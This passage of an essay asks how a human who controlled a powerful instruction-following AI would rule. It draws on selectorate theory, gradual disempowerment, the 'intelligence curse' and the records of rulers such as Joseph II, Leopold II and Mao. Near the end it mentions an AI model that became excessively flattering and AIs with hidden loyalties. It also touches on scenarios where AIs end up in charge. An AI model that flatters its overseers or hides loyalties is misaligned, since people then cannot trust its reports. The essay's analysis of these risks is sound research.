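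Power in a laboratory is far from absolute. It lasts about an hour, the sums are small, and participants know that a researcher will see their choices. They also don't spend years surrounded by people who agree with them. A real controller might change far more than these participants did, since they would hear little criticism and could replace anyone who offered it. Marbut's results hint at this. Machiavellian leaders who had been in their posts a long time tended to be seen as ethical, possibly because they had reshaped their organisations' idea of what was ethical.

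In another respect, the laboratory may have given people more reason to be greedy than the future Herd has in mind would. Bendahan's leaders were competing with their followers for a limited amount of money. A controller with enormous wealth would gain less by taking a little more, so the experiment doesn't show that they would be greedy. But it does count against the idea that people behave well as soon as they feel secure, because many leaders took more than their share even though their followers couldn't remove them.

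### Whether anyone could test for decency

If character matters this much, checking it before handing over control would make sense. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* mentions the possibility of requiring "non-malevolence" for political office or for influence over powerful new technologies. It adds that very little work on the subject exists.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidates are unfit, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the fit. Twenty unfit candidates and 810 fit ones pass, so the unfit share falls from 10% of all candidates to 2.4% of those who pass. This is a large improvement, but the test also rejects 90 fit candidates, more than the 80 unfit ones it catches.

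If candidates learn to fake the test and it catches only 30% of the unfit, 70 unfit candidates pass alongside the 810 fit candidates, so 8% of those who pass are unfit. The test then achieves very little, and it may do harm if people trust the result and relax other safeguards.

Today's tests would be easy to fake. The scales in the sadism experiments ask people whether they enjoy hurting others, and someone hoping to control a transformative AI would have far more reason to lie than students answering for course credit did. The candidates most important to catch are also likely to be the best at faking. Althaus and Baumann expect them to have the self-control and social skill to avoid detection, and point out that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

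Althaus and Baumann therefore propose research into measures that people can't easily manipulate. The most practical measure is to ask people who already know the candidate. Marbut's work suggests asking former subordinates and guaranteeing them anonymity, because they see behaviour that bosses and colleagues miss. Investigators could also interview the candidate's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, as they do for top-secret security clearances. But a skilled manipulator may have charmed these people, or may bribe or threaten them.

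A more speculative idea is to measure the brain's response to the sight of people or animals in pain. A lack of distress, or signs of pleasure, would be a warning. To build such a test, researchers would need brain scans of people already known to be malevolent. The obvious volunteers are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison, and they may differ from the disciplined ones who escape diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann add that the test would require a lot of scientific progress, and that judging people by their brains instead of their actions raises ethical problems.

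They still think a reliable test could be valuable because it would make private suspicions public. Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but anyone who said so risked punishment, and others could dismiss the claim as slander. A trusted test result would be harder to dismiss. This is plausible in a country with a free press and rival candidates, but a test would have helped much less once those men controlled the police.

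A good test of the four traits would also miss fanatics who have none of them, and it would describe candidates only as they were on the day they took it. If power changes controllers as it changed Bendahan's honest leaders, examiners would need to test them again after they gained control, when they could refuse.

The examiners would have a good deal of power. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. If people had to pass the test to control a transformative AI, the examiners could decide who was allowed to compete, and ambitious people would try to control the marking.

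## What rulers do to stay in power, and what changes when AI replaces their supporters

Habryka's premise that rulers are cruel mostly to keep power comes from selectorate theory, which four political scientists developed in the early 2000s to explain how leaders stay in office.

The theory explains a lot of both good and bad government without assuming that the rulers are good or bad people, so it supports a more worrying conclusion as well as Habryka's hopeful one.

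### How rulers buy loyalty

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory as a mathematical model. The selectorate is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. It may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few generals in a dictatorship.

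Leaders can spend money on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which only their supporters receive. They can also spend it on public goods, such as fair courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. They keep whatever they don't spend.

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth 20 to each person in the country. A ruler with ten essential supporters can instead give each of them 100, and they will prefer the money. If the ruler needs a hundred supporters, each can get only 10, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. Which option supporters prefer therefore depends on how many of them the ruler needs, even if the ruler's character stays the same.

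In practice, a ruler with few supporters can pay them far less than the whole budget. A rival could offer the ruler's ten supporters the full budget of 1,000, or 100 each, to change sides. But once in power, the rival would choose a permanent coalition and might leave them out. If 1,000 people are eligible for its ten places, each supporter has a 1% chance of getting one.

We can work out the ruler's bill in a simplified version of the model that leaves out public goods. Suppose supporters care 90% as much about next year's pay as about this year's, and so on for later years. Being paid an amount *g* every year is then worth 10*g* to them. Changing sides is worth 100 now, plus a 1% chance of later payments worth 9*g*. They are just willing to stay when the two are equal:

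10*g* = 100 + 0.09*g*

The ruler pays each of the ten supporters about 10, or about 100 in total, and keeps about 900, even though a rival has offered everything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that rulers can hold such money in reserve to buy loyalty in a crisis, so some of the 900 may not be free to spend.

Two of the four, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, later wrote a popular version of the theory, *The Dictator's Handbook*. They argue that leaders do whatever keeps them in power and care about their subjects only when they have to. They say in the opening pages that not even Hitler, Stalin or Genghis Khan had sole control, because no leader can govern alone. The last of the book's five rules for rulers, as listed in *selectorate theory*, is not to take your supporters' money and give it to the masses. A kind dictator who breaks this rule may soon lose power to someone less kind.

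Peter Turchin, in *the new machiavelli*, rejects the theory because it treats people as purely selfish, an assumption he thinks thousands of economics experiments have disproved. He has a point, since some officials refuse bribes and some soldiers die for causes that bring them no personal gain. But the theory can still usefully describe the pressure on rulers, even if it leaves out much of what they and their supporters want.

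### When AI does the supporters' work

Rulers need supporters largely because somebody has to collect taxes, guard the palace and carry out orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need protects ordinary people, including those who can't vote. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Officials and judges can apply a harsh law leniently.

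An instruction-following AI could take over all of this work. The state could tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, and machines could do the jobs of soldiers, police and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government really controlled them, would not build power bases of their own or challenge orders out of conviction. This would make them very attractive to a ruler who cared most about control.

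The same could happen inside a company. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 because the company could hardly have carried on without them. If AI systems could have done their jobs, the board could have let the employees leave.

The winning coalition would then shrink, but in the simplified model the ruler would spend about as much on it until the last supporter became unnecessary, when the spending would fall to zero. If the ruler still needed one person's support, a rival could offer that person the whole 1,000, so the ruler would have to pay them about 100 a year, ten times what each of the ten supporters received.

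The last supporters might include an engineer who can retrain the AI or the head of the only factory that makes its chips. A controller who depended on five such people would have strong reasons to bribe them, spy on them and turn them against one another. The theory also predicts that such a controller would do very little for everyone else. So before becoming completely secure, a controller may run the kind of regime that the theory predicts will govern worst, and nobody knows how long that stage would last.

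Some of these people might remain essential for years. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, allows for a period in which AI does the office work and people still do manual labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots improve slowly, or a shortage of chips delays automation, workers will keep some bargaining power in the meantime.

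### Habryka's hopeful conclusion

Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that much of what looks like evil in leaders comes from the demands of staying in power. A ruler who depends on a small winning coalition has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and repress the public, whatever they would prefer. He guesses that Putin doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of generals who might overthrow him. Putin probably does enjoy being admired, but that doesn't require his admirers to suffer. Habryka thinks Putin could stop doing most of the terrible things he does now if nobody could remove him.

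This seems right about some kinds of repression. A ruler who censors newspapers because they help opponents organise gains nothing from it once there are no opponents to fear. Generosity would also become safer, since no supporters could punish the controller for giving their share to the poor.

But the theory alone can't show that a secure ruler would be kind. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power and, once secure, to control as much money as they can. A secure leader with only those motives would keep everything. Habryka's argument therefore works only if the theory is right about the pressure on rulers but incomplete about what they want. That is possible, but he needs other evidence of rulers' goodwill, and he mostly offers the observation that powerful people have friends, love some of those around them and want their countries to do well.

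People who commented on his post also doubted that a ruler could leave the job's habits behind. One argued that the ability to reach the top is largely the ability to stop rivals from joining forces, and that nobody can separate this from the rest of a person's character. On this view, Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup. Another thought that plenty of people come to value ruthlessness itself and would defend that value after they stopped needing it. Habryka replied that people get bored and imagine how they might have lived differently, so reflection should weaken such habits. (A third commenter said that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once the checks on them disappeared, which a historical comparison would have to test.)

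People act on the danger they perceive, and even a controller who was impossible to remove might fear a coup. An AI could report that no plot exists, but even a sane controller might suspect it of the hidden loyalties that Davidson warns about. The controller's safest response might be to get rid of everyone who understood how the system worked.

### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine start from the same dependence but reach a much darker conclusion. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A company pays for its engineers' meals because they could otherwise work for a competitor, and a government builds schools because educated citizens pay more tax. If AI earns the money and no revolt can succeed, states and companies lose any incentive to invest in people, which Drago and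 Laine call the intelligence curse.

They compare it with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil doesn't need a skilled population to tax, only enough workers to get the oil to port. The economist Mancur Olson described a ruler as a stationary bandit, who robs people less than a wandering bandit would because he wants them to have something for him to take next year. A ruler with oil income has less reason to hold back, because he doesn't depend on what his subjects produce.

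Some statistical evidence supports this. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) found that when revolution threatened, governments that could rely on oil revenue or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian. Governments without such revenue tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic.

Some public goods help both the government and its opponents. A free press and freedom of assembly make the economy more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolt. A ruler who depends on taxes has to accept some of that risk, while a ruler with oil can avoid it by banning meetings. A controller whose AI did all the productive work would lose even less by banning them. So a well-meaning controller who still felt insecure might cure everyone's diseases, since healthy people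 would pose little threat to a ruler guarded by machines, but never allow a free newspaper.

But oil revenue doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades came to power. Both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil wealth to itself.

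Eibl and Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Comparing only Oman and Equatorial Guinea can't show whether fear or the sultan's character mattered more. If it was fear, AI could remove that motive by making uprisings hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to do. If it was character, people would have to hope that their AI-backed ruler was more like the sultan than like Equatorial Guinea's president.

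Norway is the most encouraging case. It used its oil wealth to benefit its people, but it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine think AI would be a harder test than oil, because it keeps improving and never runs out. They conclude that most people would at best depend on the charity of whoever controlled the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has to plan any of this. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as machines become better than them at each job. Every company or state has a reason to replace people with machines, and those that refuse fall behind. Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would help people financially, but the state would no longer depend on its citizens for support. They would depend on it instead, which would give it more leverage over them and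 take away much of theirs.

This process could eventually leave nobody in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments in which politicians still sign the laws but rely on AI systems to write and explain them. If nobody understands the choices well enough to give a real order, the character of the person signing hardly matters. Their warning covers both the loss of human control and what people who keep control will do, but only the second bears on how decent a controller needs to be.

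### Why a secure controller's character matters more

Habryka, Drago and Laine disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rulers do some terrible things and some useful ones because they depend on other people. Habryka focuses on the terrible things that a secure ruler could stop doing, while Drago and Laine focus on the useful ones. A ruler who needs nobody faces neither pressure, so what happens depends largely on what that ruler wants.

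| Attitude to the public | A ruler who needs people | A controller who needs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Some goodwill | Helps when supporters allow it and represses opponents who seem dangerous | Can help everyone and has little reason to repress |
| Indifference | Keeps people productive and reasonably loyal | Has no reason to provide anything |
| Sadism | Hurts people, but needs enough of them healthy and willing to work | Can hurt people without limit |

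The governments in the first column range from bad to mediocre, while the second column includes possibly the best government anyone has had and certainly the worst. A past ruler's record may therefore be a poor guide to how that person would act as a controller. An indifferent king might have repaired the irrigation canals because he lived off the harvest, and his subjects couldn't have known that he didn't care about them.

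Noosphere89, who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about markets. Modern capitalism can work well even if people don't care about each other, because they are useful to each other. If human labour became worthless, or employing a person made a company worse off, some real concern for others would have to replace selfishness.

Even slight concern might be enough, but only for the people it covers. A commenter on Habryka's post expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, and thought this would make them fantastically rich in an automated economy, but wouldn't say the same of every world leader. A past ruler who didn't care about a minority might still have needed its farmers and soldiers, but a controller with AI wouldn't need them.

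Removing the pressure therefore strengthens the case for accepting a controller with some goodwill, but weakens it for one who merely isn't sadistic. That lowest standard of minimal decency looks more acceptable in ordinary politics, where an indifferent leader has other reasons to keep people alive.

### Pressure from rival controllers

This all assumes that a single controller has become secure, but several people or governments might control powerful AIs at the same time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith list three threats to a leader: rivals within the political system, mass movements and foreign enemies. An obedient AI could protect its controller from the first two, but the controller could still face a foreign enemy with an equally powerful AI.

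Rivals would put pressure on such a controller whatever their character. A decent person might attack first because they expected an attack, or hide their plans from the public to keep them from an enemy. Drago and Laine argue that competition would also discourage generosity. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind one that invested the money in more AI.

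How far a generous controller would fall behind depends on how much it gave away. Suppose two controllers start with equal resources, and what they invest grows at the same rate. One invests everything, while the other gives away a tenth of its resources every year and invests the rest. After ten years, the generous controller has about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) of what the other has. If it gave away only a thousandth each year, it would have about 99%.

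This is a reason for hope if the economy has already grown a thousandfold, since a thousandth of it would then equal today's world output. If it had grown only tenfold, giving the same amount would take a tenth. Rivalry would therefore be most dangerous early on, when helping people would take a larger share of the economy and the contest was still undecided. Even a controller who planned to be generous after winning might let many people die first. If the contest were close enough, a ruthless controller might refuse to give even the 1%.

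A commenter on Habryka's post raised a different version of this problem, in which AI models, or even copies of one model, develop opposing ideologies and split into factions. Habryka replied that the AIs would probably end up in charge in such a world, and that they would be better than people at negotiating an end to the race. The commenter accepted that a human ruler's personality would then matter little. But the AIs' skill at negotiating doesn't help if they remain obedient to people who distrust each other. Those people could get excellent advice from their AIs about how to make peace and still order them to prepare for war.

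Rivals who each controlled an instruction-following AI might reach a settlement, especially if their AIs could verify that both sides were keeping to it. They might also remain in a stand-off for decades. The low guess about sadism in the comment on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* would then offer little reassurance, because it is about people under no pressure, and a controller who won would have spent the whole contest learning to treat other people as threats.

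## What the record of absolute rulers shows

No past ruler was as secure as the controller Herd imagines, but many ruled for decades without having to win an election or obey a parliament. Their records can help us judge how much one person's qualities matter when few people can refuse them, and whether good intentions were enough. Economists have measured the effects of rulers' ability with some precision. The evidence about intentions is much less precise and comes mostly from individual cases.

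### Inbred monarchs and the fortunes of their states

Comparing good kings with bad ones proves little by itself, because historians may call a king wise because his country prospered, and a capable heir may be easier to raise in a prosperous country. To get around this, *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses inbreeding as a source of chance variation in rulers' ability. European royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this harmed their children, and the heir usually inherited the crown regardless of ability.

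The ability grades come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who assessed monarchs in 1913 using reference books and national histories. Across 339 reigns in 13 states, he judged 123 rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how well each state did, including its finances, army, trade, law and order, and the condition of its people. Ottinger and Voigtländer added changes in the state's territory and urban population during each reign, which don't depend on a historian's opinion.

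The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain had a coefficient of 25.36%, although his parents were only uncle and niece, because their ancestors had intermarried for generations. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who inherited the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and Spain did well during his reign.

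Rulers one standard deviation more inbred scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on ability, and their states' territory grew by about 5% less over the reign. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of ability. A ruler one standard deviation more able added about 16% to the state's territory and 14% to its urban population.

This works only if inbreeding affected states solely through the ruler's ability. It would mislead us if, for instance, royal families tended to marry their cousins when the state was already in trouble, so that inbred children inherited weak countries. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from further back in the family tree, and got similar results. Woods's prejudices make the finding more convincing, if anything, because he believed that marriages between successful dynasties produced superior rulers and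 so had no reason to underrate inbred kings.

Where monarchs had faced few limits on their authority in the years before a reign began, a one standard deviation increase in the new ruler's ability added about 14% to territory and 16% to urban population. Where the limits had been substantial, ability made no detectable difference. In England, monarchs' ability mattered before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger. The estimate for constrained rulers is less certain than the main result because inbreeding predicts their ability less reliably, but a simpler, direct comparison of inbreeding with how states did shows the same pattern.

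Strong parliaments seem to have limited both the harm done by foolish kings and the good done by clever ones. That trade-off may have been worthwhile. Urban populations also tended to grow faster under constrained monarchs, though this correlation may have other causes.

### What happened when leaders died

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for a similar effect in modern countries. Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a new leader arrives may have little to do with the leader. Jones and Olken therefore studied deaths in office from natural causes or accidents, whose timing has nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 leaders who died this way between 1945 and 2000 and for whom there was enough data. They left out assassinations, which might be a response to a country's problems.

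For each death, the study compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after. The changes were larger than normal for those countries, by an amount implying that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

The effect of leaders on economic growth came from autocrats. Among them, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points, enough to make an economy about 50% larger after twenty years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature.

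| What changed | Effect of a ruler one standard deviation better, with few checks | Effect with strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Territory over a reign (Ottinger and Voigtländer) | About 14% more | None detectable |
| Urban population over a reign (Ottinger and Voigtländer) | About 16% more | None detectable |
| Economic growth per year (Jones and Olken) | About 2.1 points more, among autocrats | None detectable, among democratic leaders |

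In some countries, economic growth changed greatly after the leader died. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% a year after his death. But the average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero, because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones.

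Jones and Olken also tested a version of Lord Acton's claim that power corrupts. If rulers get worse the longer they hold power, growth should tend to pick up more when a long-serving ruler dies. They found no such pattern, even among autocrats. This is mild evidence against the claim, made by a commenter on Habryka's post, that dictators became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. The evidence is weak because a dictator can become much crueller without growth falling, and because years in office are a poor measure of how few checks remain.

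### Why a good record is hard to recognise

Leaders can matter a great deal in general even if we can't tell which ones were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They could confidently distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of the 650 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data.

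Luck affects yearly growth much more than leaders do. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for leaders' effects and 5 for each year's luck. Luck partly averages out over time, so its effect on average growth shrinks with the square root of the number of years. It is still about 2.2 points after five years (5 divided by √5) and about 1.6 after ten. So even a leader's ten-year record reflects luck slightly more than it reflects the leader.

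One study found that average economic growth in office was such a poor guide to a leader's quality that it would be more accurate to assume all leaders were equally good. Autocrats seem to vary more in quality than democratic leaders, but their countries' growth is also more erratic, so the good ones are no easier to identify. The leader with the largest positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana, whom many people already admired. The one with the most clearly negative effect was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions.

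A track record is a poor way to find an exceptionally good person to control a transformative AI. Even if a candidate has run a company or a country for ten years, their apparent success could easily be luck. A record is much more useful for ruling some people out, because an act such as ordering a massacre is not a matter of luck.

A larger problem is that these studies measure ability and growth more than kindness. Woods tried to leave moral traits out of his grades for intellect. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that capable monarchs fought fewer foreign wars, won more of their battles, and improved living conditions. But cities within a capable ruler's existing borders grew no faster than usual, and most of the gain in urban population came from taking territory. Easterly and Pennings point out that being good for growth is different from being good for welfare, and that many of history's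 "great men" are almost as famous for tyranny.

If an AI supplied the competence that a ruler like Carlos II lacked, the differences these studies measured might shrink. Differences in what rulers want would remain, and the studies provide very little evidence about those. Their finding about checks probably still applies to rulers with such an AI. If a parliament could keep a king's stupidity from doing much damage, it could presumably do the same with his malice, though it would also limit his generosity.

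### Joseph II and the limits of good intentions

Joseph II ruled the Habsburg lands on his own from 1780 to 1790, and his aims were more humane than those of most monarchs. He allowed Protestants and Orthodox Christians to worship and lifted many restrictions on Jews. He gave serfs the right to marry, move away and learn a trade without their lord's permission, and his penal code of 1787 dropped the death penalty for ordinary crimes. He also travelled under a false name and accepted petitions from ordinary people, so he knew far more about their lives than a monarch who stayed at court.

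But Joseph governed by decree and made little effort to persuade anyone. He avoided being crowned in Hungary, because he would have had to swear to respect its constitution, and then made German the language of its administration. In 1784 he told his subjects to bury their dead in sacks instead of coffins, partly to save wood, and had to withdraw the order after an outcry. Many convicts he spared from execution had to haul barges along the Danube, and a large share of them died.

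By the end of 1789, rebels had driven Joseph II's troops out of most of the Austrian Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium). Hungary was close to revolt, and landowners were resisting a tax reform that would have let peasants keep 70% of what they produced. In January 1790 Joseph revoked most of his reforms in Hungary, but kept religious toleration and the new freedoms for serfs. He died a few weeks later, and his brother abandoned the tax reform.

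Someone who thinks minimal decency is enough could argue that Joseph needed only a more obedient state. Nobles blocked his tax reform because it would have cost them money, and machines would have collected the tax despite their opposition. This reading is reasonable, and it suggests that a well-meaning controller could help poor people faster than any past king.

The same obedient state would also have carried out his other orders. Joseph learned from the outcry over burials that he had misjudged something people cared about deeply, and the revolts made him give back some local liberties he had no good reason to take. A controller with AI police could ignore both the outcry and the revolts. Joseph's case suggests that resistance blocked some of a decent ruler's best ideas and some of his worst, and nobody could have removed it for only the best ones.

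### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II of Belgium ruled very differently under two systems. At home he was a constitutional monarch who needed his ministers' signatures and parliament's money. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave the vote to all adult men, although some had more votes than others. From 1885 he was also the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium. He never visited it, and he answered to almost nobody for how he ruled it.

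Leopold's government in the Congo claimed all land it considered vacant, along with the rubber and ivory on it. It set quotas for villages and paid its agents commissions on what they collected. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. Many soldiers also had to turn in a severed hand for each bullet they had used, to prove they had not wasted it on hunting, and some cut hands off living people to make up the number.

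The death toll is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Estimates of the fall in population range from about a million to well over ten million. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) puts it at roughly ten million, counting murder, hunger, disease and a collapse in births. Epidemics would have killed many people under any ruler, but forced labour and flight from the soldiers made them worse.

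There is little reason to think Leopold wanted Congolese people to suffer for its own sake. He wanted money, which he spent partly on grand buildings in Belgium, and his victims were thousands of miles away. He would therefore probably have passed the lowest threshold for decency. His character was presumably the same in Brussels, where he did nothing comparable. Selectorate theory would attribute the contrast to his needing the support of far more people in Belgium than in the Congo.

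Herd's side can fairly reply that Leopold terrorised people because he needed them to collect rubber, and that a controller with robots would have no use for forced labour. That would remove the motive for the hostages and the quotas, but it would not give someone like Leopold a reason to leave people on land he wanted, or to spend anything on treating their diseases.

Other people had to force the change. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, which suggested that nobody was paying for the rubber. Missionaries published photographs, and a British consul, Roger Casement, wrote a damning report in 1904. Leopold attacked his critics and paid for favourable press coverage until the Belgian state took the territory from him in 1908. Morel and Casement could expose Leopold because they were beyond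 his power, and nobody would be in that position if one controller ruled everywhere.

### The famine that officials hid from Mao

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged China's farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into other work, such as making steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials competed to report record harvests, because reporting a modest one could make them look disloyal. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes that year, but the real figure was about 200 million.

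False figures like these can cause starvation even if everybody follows the rules. If the state levies a quarter of a supposed harvest of 375 million tonnes, it takes about 94 million, which is nearly half of a real harvest of 200 million. Officials who had invented their figures then searched peasants' homes for grain that did not exist, while China continued to export food.

Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. The lowest figures rely on official death registrations. Demographers who allowed for unregistered deaths mostly reached higher figures, often around 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million in *Tombstone*. The historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in provincial party archives, estimated at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). The estimates differ partly because nobody knows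 exactly how many people would have died without the famine.

Mao had some warning that the Leap was going wrong. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising it. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others with similar doubts. The next year was the famine's deadliest. Officials lied to Mao, but he had shown them that he would punish people who told the truth.

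The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. He says newspapers and opposition politicians tell the government that people are starving, and elections give ministers, who rarely die in famines themselves, a reason to care. Mao's China lacked both safeguards. Sen quotes Mao telling party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not understand what was happening lower down.

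A free press is less useful against everyday deprivation than against famine. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine caused. Indian newspapers reported famine as a scandal but treated everyday malnutrition as normal, so governments responded more strongly to famine.

A truthful AI would address only one of Sen's two reasons. It could have told Mao how large the harvest was and which counties were starving, probably faster than any newspaper, but it could not have given him a reason to act if he didn't already have one. Accurate information might be enough to stop a controller with some goodwill who was making the same mistake, but it would not move an indifferent one to act.

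### Whether courtiers misled good kings

The callous hereditary monarchs Herd read about usually had advisers who turned their attention from ordinary people to the concerns of a small elite. In a rough tally of rulers who had lived under little pressure, the commenter who argues much as Herd does judged about half to be pretty good, and said that nobles had captured the rest, who neglected commoners to please their friends.

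This is the most hopeful reading of the record because it attributes most of the harm to the court. An AI with no property or relatives to protect could tell the ruler what the courtiers had left out. The commenter thought this would end the courtiers' control over the ruler at least some of the time, especially if the ruler lived long enough to become curious.

But the tally doesn't list the rulers or define a good one, so "about half" is only an impression. Woods also found roughly equal numbers of capable and incapable monarchs, but he was grading their intelligence, so his result doesn't confirm the tally. Many hereditary monarchs were also less secure than they look now, because they had ambitious brothers and cousins to worry about.

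Another participant suspected that the story of the misled king was itself flattering. People in many countries have believed that their ruler was just and would help them if his wicked advisers let him know the truth. Russian peasants, for example, believed the tsar was good and blamed the nobles and officials around him. The story suits almost everyone who tells it, because the king escapes blame and his subjects can complain about a tax without committing treason.

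Someone else in the discussion suggested a less cynical explanation, that peasants appealed to the king because they wanted to ally with him against the nobles between them. The Cultural Revolution was a later example, in which Mao encouraged young people to attack the headquarters of the party he led, but not to attack him. In cases like this, people may have had good tactical reasons to call the ruler innocent, whether or not they believed it.

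The story of a kind king deceived by his courtiers fits none of the three rulers above well. Joseph fought his nobles and went out to meet his subjects. Leopold learned about the atrocities from published reports, and had much of the Congo state's archive burned before he handed the territory over, which a deceived man would not have done. Mao comes closest, but he had punished a minister for telling him the truth. Three cases can't show that the story was never true, and some rulers, such as Carlos II, were at the mercy of the people around them. But the cases suggest that rulers often chose or created their own ignorance, and an AI adviser would help such rulers much less than it would help deceived ones.

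### How an AI adviser would differ from a court

An AI has some advantages over a courtier. It need not fear exile or seek power for its family. It could read every hospital record in the country and report on villages that no minister had visited. A controller could also ask several separate systems the same question and compare their answers, which would make it harder for one adviser to decide what the controller hears.

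On the other hand, the controller decides how the AI is trained. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The flattery was unintended, but people tend to reward answers that please them. A controller who became irritable at bad news could produce the same effect without noticing, by keeping the versions of the AI that upset them least. The controller might have to retrain only one system to stop hearing the truth, while Mao had to frighten thousands of officials.

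Past rulers also needed other people. Joseph gave way because landowners and soldiers could resist him, and Leopold used violence because he needed workers. A secure controller may therefore have less reason to be cruel than the historical record suggests, but the record contains almost no examples of how such a person would behave if they didn't care about other people.

All these rulers also died, usually while their successors still remembered how to govern differently. Jones and Olken could measure the effect of leaders only because death removed 57 of them. Nobody managed to remove Mao, and China's recovery from his policies began in earnest after he died in 1976, at 82. If advanced medicine kept the controller of an AI alive indefinitely, and nobody could remove him, recovery from his bad policies would depend on him changing his mind.

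## Great harm without cruelty: indifference, moral error and ideological certainty

Leopold II seems to have had no particular wish to hurt anyone in the Congo, but millions of people died there under his rule. His reign is a problem for the premise that nearly everyone has a little goodwill and that it extends to the people their decisions affect. Nearly everyone may have some goodwill, but it may not extend that far. A controller could be fond of their family, their country and most of humanity, and still give no weight to the interests of some beings. They could also be wrong about what is good for people, or so sure of a cause that they would kill for it.

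### Beings the controller doesn't care about

A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* worried less about a sadistic ruler than about one indifferent to the suffering of some group. Such a ruler wouldn't have to be a psychopath, just someone whose concern for others is as limited as most people's and stays that way after they gain power.

Habryka replied by asking why anyone would create large numbers of beings they didn't care about. He expects that if a controller is completely indifferent to some kind of person, there will be no people of that kind. This is some reassurance about beings who don't exist yet, but much less about a minority that already exists and needs food.

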